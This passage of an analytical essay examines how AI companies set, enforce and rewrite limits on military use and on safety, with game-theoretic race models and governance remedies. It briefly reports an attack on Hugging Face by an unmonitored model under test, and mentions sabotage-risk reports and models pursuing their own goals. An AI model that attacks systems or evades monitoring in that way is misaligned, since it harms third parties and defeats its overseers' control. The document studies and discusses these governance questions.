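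If that report is accurate, Google's limits are the weakest of the three. The phrase "not intended for" is closer to a product description than a prohibition, the department decides what oversight is appropriate, and Google has agreed to loosen the filters that might enforce the limit. Google had dropped its list of banned uses the year before, so the deal didn't contradict its published principles.

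Some of its employees objected anyway. In March a group of Google and OpenAI employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In Lin's court, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing how the technology could go catastrophically wrong. In April several hundred Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google wouldn't know how the military was using its models on a classified network and couldn't stop harmful uses.

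This was a better argument than a general objection to military work because it identified what was missing from the contract. Google went ahead with the agreement anyway. In 2018, by contrast, Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft acted on a breach that journalists had found. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had collected Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on an enormous scale and was storing the recordings on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians in any country, while Anthropic's red line protects only Americans.

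Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After The Guardian's report, it opened a second review with outside lawyers, who examined Microsoft's business records, such as accounts and emails, but not the customer's data.

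On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for the unit, but continued other work for Israel's defence ministry, including cybersecurity. It could act quickly once it decided, because the services ran on its own computers.

The company's terms clearly banned this use, and it could cut off service, but it depended on reporters to discover the problem. It had a respectable reason for not looking, since hospitals and banks don't want their cloud provider reading their files. Still, the second review found useful evidence in records other than the customer's files. A provider could check such records routinely and ask questions when, for example, an intelligence agency suddenly rents enough storage for millions of hours of audio.

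| Supplier and customer | Limits in the contract | Who interprets them | Can the company see the use? | Can it stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the US Defense Department, until 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Disputed | No | Not once the department has the model |
| OpenAI and the US Defense Department | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent control of weapons where the rules require a human | Mostly the department | Partly, through its cloud and cleared staff | Partly, through filters or by ending the contract |
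| Google and the US Defense Department, as reported | Models "not intended for" mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight | The department | Probably very little | It has no veto over lawful uses |
| Microsoft and the Israeli military | No mass surveillance of civilians | Microsoft | Only through business records | Yes, on its own cloud |

A limit on use needs a contract term, a way to detect breaches and a way to cut off service. A weakness in any one of these reduces the value of the other two. Suppose a contract covers 90% of the uses a company wants to prevent, and the company detects 20% of breaches and can stop 80% of those. It then stops 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 14%, of the forbidden uses. Perfecting the contract would raise that only to 16%, while detecting 60% of breaches would raise it to about 43%. This calculation leaves out customers who obey the contract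 without being watched, but it suggests that companies should worry less about wording and more about detection.

### Does refusing prevent the use?

A company that refuses may lose the money while another supplier gives the customer what it wanted. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department, which seemed to confirm this. The Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

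Suppose four companies could supply a use and one refuses. Its refusal prevents the use only if the other three also refuse. If each of them has an independent 50% chance of refusing, there is a 12.5% chance that all three will. If the government's treatment of Anthropic cuts each rival's chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that all three refuse falls to 0.8%. A customer that can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers doesn't need any supplier's permission, although it may have to accept a weaker model.

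But substitutes are rarely perfect. The department allowed up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing it was difficult. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, after the designation. If the best model is much better than the next one, a refusal can delay a use or make it less effective. The gap in quality matters more for autonomous weapons, where a less reliable model might be too dangerous to deploy, than for surveillance, where it may be good enough.

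A refusal can also change what rivals agree to. OpenAI's contract and Google's reported one both mention the two uses that Anthropic had refused, and OpenAI strengthened its wording after a public argument that Anthropic had started. Nobody can prove that those clauses would be missing if Anthropic had not refused. But a rival that wants to hire researchers who admire Anthropic's position has a reason to ask for similar terms, and the department has a reason to grant them if it gives up little by doing so.

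Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance or attack, since the department denied wanting either use and its operations are secret. Anthropic had another reason to refuse, which doesn't depend on what rivals do. It told the department that giving up these limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. Somebody asked to help with a robbery has a good reason to refuse even if the robbers can find another driver. But the supplier's clean conscience makes no difference to the people under surveillance. A law that applied to the department whichever model it used would protect them better.

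## Why do companies rewrite their own limits, and what makes that harder?

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline for dropping Anthropic's limits on military use. The same day, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that left out its earlier commitment to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic made this change on its own initiative while refusing to loosen its military limits for a powerful customer. Google and OpenAI had loosened limits of their own the year before, and all three companies cited competition.

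### Google's list of banned uses

Google wrote its list in 2018, after thousands of employees protested Project Maven. The list ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In February 2025, Google replaced its principles with three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It now promises human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. It also says it will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

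Google's 2018 principles also weighed benefits against risks, but they included a list of banned uses that ruled out weapons regardless of the benefit. Without that list, a large enough benefit could justify a weapon. A salesperson could tell from the list that a targeting system was off limits, but under the new principles somebody has to decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They also argued that companies and governments should work together on goals that include national security. Human rights groups objected. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people.

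Google's removal of the list is hard to defend as fixing a faulty rule. Google gave no example of a harmless project that the list had blocked, and the 2018 principles had explicitly allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. By April 2026, Google had reportedly agreed to let the Defense Department use its models for any lawful purpose.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

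Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause back to the policy's first version, in 2023, when Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

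Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse on its own. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. The current version, which took effect on 8 July, says of these recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

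Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this hadn't happened yet. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had more to do with how the policy worked:

- Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high.
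- A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".
- Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If crossing it would delay the company by six months, and the evidence is evenly balanced, staff will be tempted to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Removing the delay makes it easier for them to answer honestly, but it also means their answer has less effect on what the company does.

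Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a detailed case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model hadn't reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder. Awkwardly, the new policy removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so it hadn't simply avoided the work, but it no longer had to make the case.

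The threshold that replaced it requires AI to double the overall pace of progress. If models normally become 9 times more capable in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to become about 81 times more capable in the same time. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. This may be sensible, because progress that isn't accelerating gives the company more time to react. It also means a model could do most of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold.

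Anthropic added two duties. Every three to six months, it now publishes reports on the risks of its models, including some models that it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards.

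Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The company told Business Insider, according to Firstpost, that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that the company had let people believe the commitment was binding, and that other labs would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

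### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

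OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards, but not to drop them, if a rival has already released a similar model. This is narrower than what Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, which was that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model in that situation. How much OpenAI could reduce its safeguards depends on what would-be attackers do. Suppose a rival's safeguards block 60% of attempts to get help with a weapon, OpenAI's block 95%, and anybody who fails with one model tries the other. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 43% of attackers get help. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked only 70%, they would still block more than the rival's, but 58% of attackers would get help.

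An honest assessment should reject a cut like that. The clause gives OpenAI much more room to cut when a rival's safeguards block almost nothing, since attackers would use the rival's model instead. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, probably while losing customers to that rival.

Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company had updated the framework but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given some extra training. OpenAI's list of 12 key changes doesn't include this one. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and better organised, but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI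 didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Other parts of the revision corrected mistakes. OpenAI used to retest a model's dangerous abilities after adding safeguards, to see whether the risk had fallen. This works if the safeguard is training the model to refuse, but not if it is a team that detects and bans dangerous customers, which doesn't change what the model can do. OpenAI called the old method "flawed" and now assesses each safeguard separately.

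In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But before it published an update, it determined that Astra might be Critical, so it had to work out the safeguards for a model it had already built. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the old framework to rate Astra.

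This rewrite looks more like a correction. The old framework mostly covered releases, while the attack on Hugging Face came from a model under test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, but didn't say whether it would keep the clause about rivals.

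### Weakening or correcting?

A changed limit has probably been weakened rather than repaired if it allows something the old one would have stopped and the company can't show that stopping it would have been a mistake. The company's claim to have learned from experience is less useful evidence, because it will say that in either case.

| Change | Company's reason | Weakening or correction? |
|---|---|---|
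| Google removes its banned uses (2025) | Global competition and national security | Weakening, since Google didn't show that the list had failed |
| Anthropic tests models every six months instead of three (2024) | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | Mostly correction, though a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause (2026) | Rivals might not stop | Weakening, with a public explanation |
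| Anthropic replaces its threshold for AI research (2026) | The old one was hard to measure | Some of both |
| OpenAI stops retesting models to judge safeguards (2025) | The tests missed some safeguards | Correction |
| OpenAI may respond to a rival's release (2025) | The rival would already have raised the risk | Weakening, with conditions |
| OpenAI plans to cover training more fully (2026) | The old rules missed an important danger | Correction, if the final text is as strong as the announcement |

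A company can correct a real problem with a rule and also make the rule easier to meet, as Anthropic did when it changed its testing schedule. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A longer interval between tests addressed the cause, but it also meant that the company would miss fewer deadlines. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies stopped prioritising risks just as their systems approached them. Changing a rule two weeks after it nearly took effect deserves more suspicion than changing it years before it applies.

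### Why more rivals can mean less caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each lab is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a lab down, so the lab with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's caution. Each lab gets 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if it wins safely, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity, or how much the lab minds losing.

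Suppose five labs each choose a caution of 0.8, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and none knows its own skill or anyone else's. Each has a 20% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If one lab lowers its caution to 0.6, its chance of winning rises to 30% and its expected payoff rises to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The other labs have the same incentive, and the cuts stop only when everyone's caution is 0.4. Each lab's expected payoff is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, half what it was at the start, and the chance of a disaster has risen from 20% to 60%.

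With two labs, neither is tempted to cut caution. If both choose full caution, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. A lab that lowered its caution to 0.8 would win about 60% of the time, but that is worth only 0.48 once the risk of disaster is counted. The cut raises a lab's chance of winning by about ten percentage points in either race, but a lab that already has a 50% chance loses more from a possible disaster than one with a 20% chance.

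When labs know nothing about skill, they settle on a caution of *μ* / (*n* × *e*), where *n* is the number of labs, or on full caution if that number is above 1. The danger is greater if everyone knows everyone's skill, because the lab in second place can then give up all caution to try to catch up. The leader can afford only as much caution as its lead allows. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the chances of a disaster are:

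| Number of labs | Nobody knows any lab's skill | Everyone knows every lab's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

Real labs are closer to the right-hand column, because public benchmarks rank their models within days of release. If five labs with no information about anyone's skill felt less enmity, and each valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the chance of a disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. It would fall by the same amount if skill mattered twice as much (*μ* = 4), because cutting corners would then give a lab less of an advantage.

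The model supports Anthropic's claim that a careful lab can lose to careless ones. It gives less support to the conclusion that the careful lab should therefore promise less. A lab that believes its rivals are irresponsible has a respectable reason for high enmity, but that enmity still leads it to take more risks. If every lab believes it is the responsible one, they can all cut back on safety and feel justified in doing so.

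This is a thought experiment with no data behind it. It assumes a single race with one outright winner, while real labs release models every few months, learn from accidents and lose customers when a product goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on models in 2026 despite close competition, so caution doesn't always fall as far as the incentives suggest. The best evidence that competition does weaken limits is that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cited competition when they loosened theirs.

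### What happens when shareholders can sell

Pressure can also come from a company's owners, even when most of them care about more than money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that many shareholders would give up some profit to prevent harm. If preventing damage is cheaper than repairing it, it makes little sense for a company to do the damage and leave its shareholders to repair it with donations. But a takeover can defeat these shareholders' wishes, a problem Hart and Zingales called "amoral drift".

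A takeover can end a limit that most of a lab's owners want to keep. For example, a lab might refuse to sell a dangerous product, and a bidder who would sell it might offer 6% more than the lab's shares are worth. A shareholder with $10,000 of shares would gain $600 but would pay $900 to prevent the harm, so this person would vote against selling the product if the shareholders held a vote on it. But each shareholder decides separately whether to accept the bid. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this person's shares will decide the outcome, refusing the bid prevents an expected $0.09 of harm and costs $600. Nearly everyone therefore accepts the bid, and the lab drops the limit.

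Hart and Zingales suggested letting shareholders vote on company policy. This would do little at Google's parent, Alphabet, or at Meta, because their founders hold shares with extra votes. Those shares also protect both companies from hostile bids, so Google's founders could have kept the 2018 list.

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares. A listing is more likely to put pressure on them through the share price than through a takeover. Few bidders could afford either company, and a buyer would also have to deal with the nonprofit that controls OpenAI or the trust that can choose most of Anthropic's directors. But once the shares trade daily, executives and staff can see what a delay costs them, and investors who dislike the delay can sell without having to argue about safety.

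So far there is little direct evidence that going public weakens a company's limits. Google was already publicly traded when it wrote its list of limits in 2018, and Anthropic and OpenAI revised theirs before going public. The closest thing to evidence is the disputed Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company called the change streamlining before its stock market listing.

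Going public could also make a limit harder to abandon. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A lab that told investors it had strict safety rules and then quietly ignored them could have to pay damages, though one that openly changed the rules would face less legal risk.

### Laws that make labs follow their own rules

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids materially misleading statements about whether they do. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about ten minutes' revenue for a lab that earns $1 billion a week.

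The law makes it riskier for a lab to break its own rule than to rewrite it. A lab that wants to release a model its framework forbids can lawfully change the framework first, as long as it explains why. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties to publish and follow a safety framework, but was not due to take effect until January 2027.

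Companies also keep their legal promises in separate documents from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI (2026) uses its Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance document too. This makes sense, because a company that faced a penalty for every broken promise would promise less. But it also lets a lab weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document that regulators are most likely to enforce.

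The legal documents still contain some real limits. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The company decides what is acceptable, but an employee or regulator could ask to see the reasoning.

European law goes further because it doesn't depend entirely on what a company has promised. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a lab couldn't escape that duty by deleting a paragraph from its framework. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission can fine developers that breach the act up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained these powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will stop a lab from weakening its rules.

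### Boards, trusts and staff

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors may put a public mission ahead of profit. This protects a board that wants to keep an expensive limit but doesn't require it to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the mission, so the people a dangerous model might hurt have no right to sue on those grounds.

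Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but the trust has no veto and didn't prevent the rewrite in February. Two months later, Anthropic gave the trust power to ask for an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. That makes it easier for the trustees to discover a problem, though they would still have to persuade the directors to act on it.

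Fewer people can block a change at OpenAI, because the company changes its framework by the same procedure it uses to approve a release. A simple improvement for both companies would be a delay of, say, 90 days between announcing a weaker rule and using it. This would at least stop a lab from changing the rule for a model that is ready to launch.

Employees have sometimes had more influence than formal bodies. Google wrote its list in 2018 because its staff protested. But they didn't stop the company from removing the list in 2025 or agreeing to classified military work in 2026. Employees' influence probably depends on how hard they are to replace and how many object at once.

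Several senior staff had recently left OpenAI by August 2026, including Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused some of its work. This is one outsider's opinion, and people leave jobs for many reasons. A share listing could strengthen the threat of resignations, because employees who can sell their shares can more easily afford to quit. It could also weaken that threat if the most worried employees leave first, leaving nobody to object to the next rewrite.

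To raise concerns, staff also need to know what the company is doing. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But in July 2026 it narrowed access to its complete risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Other staff get a version with a few parts removed. Anthropic was growing quickly and had security reasons for the change, but fewer employees can now notice if the company leaves out something important.

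### Can outside auditors stop a rewrite?

An auditor can tell the public that a company broke its rules, but usually has no power to stop the company from changing them. Anthropic has committed to hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the results were safe, so Anthropic would pass if it weakened a rule and then followed the weaker version.

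Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports assess the substance and say whether they disagree with the company's conclusions. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticism. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the trust asks for one or if the company publishes a heavily redacted report on an extremely capable model. Williams and Freund complained that without such a review, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

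Both labs have since given outsiders more access. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. An evaluator who works inside a lab for months can compare its decisions with its rules before the public sees either. That should make it harder for the lab to weaken a rule and call the change a correction, but the arrangements are too new to have been tested by a major rewrite. They are also voluntary, so a lab could end them.

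### Promises that depend on rivals

If competition is the main reason for weakening a limit, the most direct remedy is for rivals to keep the same limit. Anthropic has tried to write this into its policy. It promises to delay a model that could greatly speed up research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

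Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Even when every rival is careful, Anthropic may not be able to tell. If it were 80% sure that each of three rivals was careful, and its doubts were unrelated, it would be only 51% sure that all three were. With five rivals, that falls to 33%. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information, and says it might also pause in other circumstances.

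The labs have also made a vaguer joint commitment. Axios reported in August that all the frontier AI companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, but that none was stopping. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important "to start building tools for coordinating this sort of pacing". The labs still needed those tools, so the letter is better evidence of a shared worry than of an agreement that restrains anyone.

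A binding agreement would require labs to be able to check on one another, probably through outside inspectors who could see how much computing power each lab was using and for what. It might also need government approval, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the labs, along with government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another. A lab that wanted to weaken a limit would then have to convince its rivals or a regulator, and could no longer justify the change just by saying that someone else might go first.
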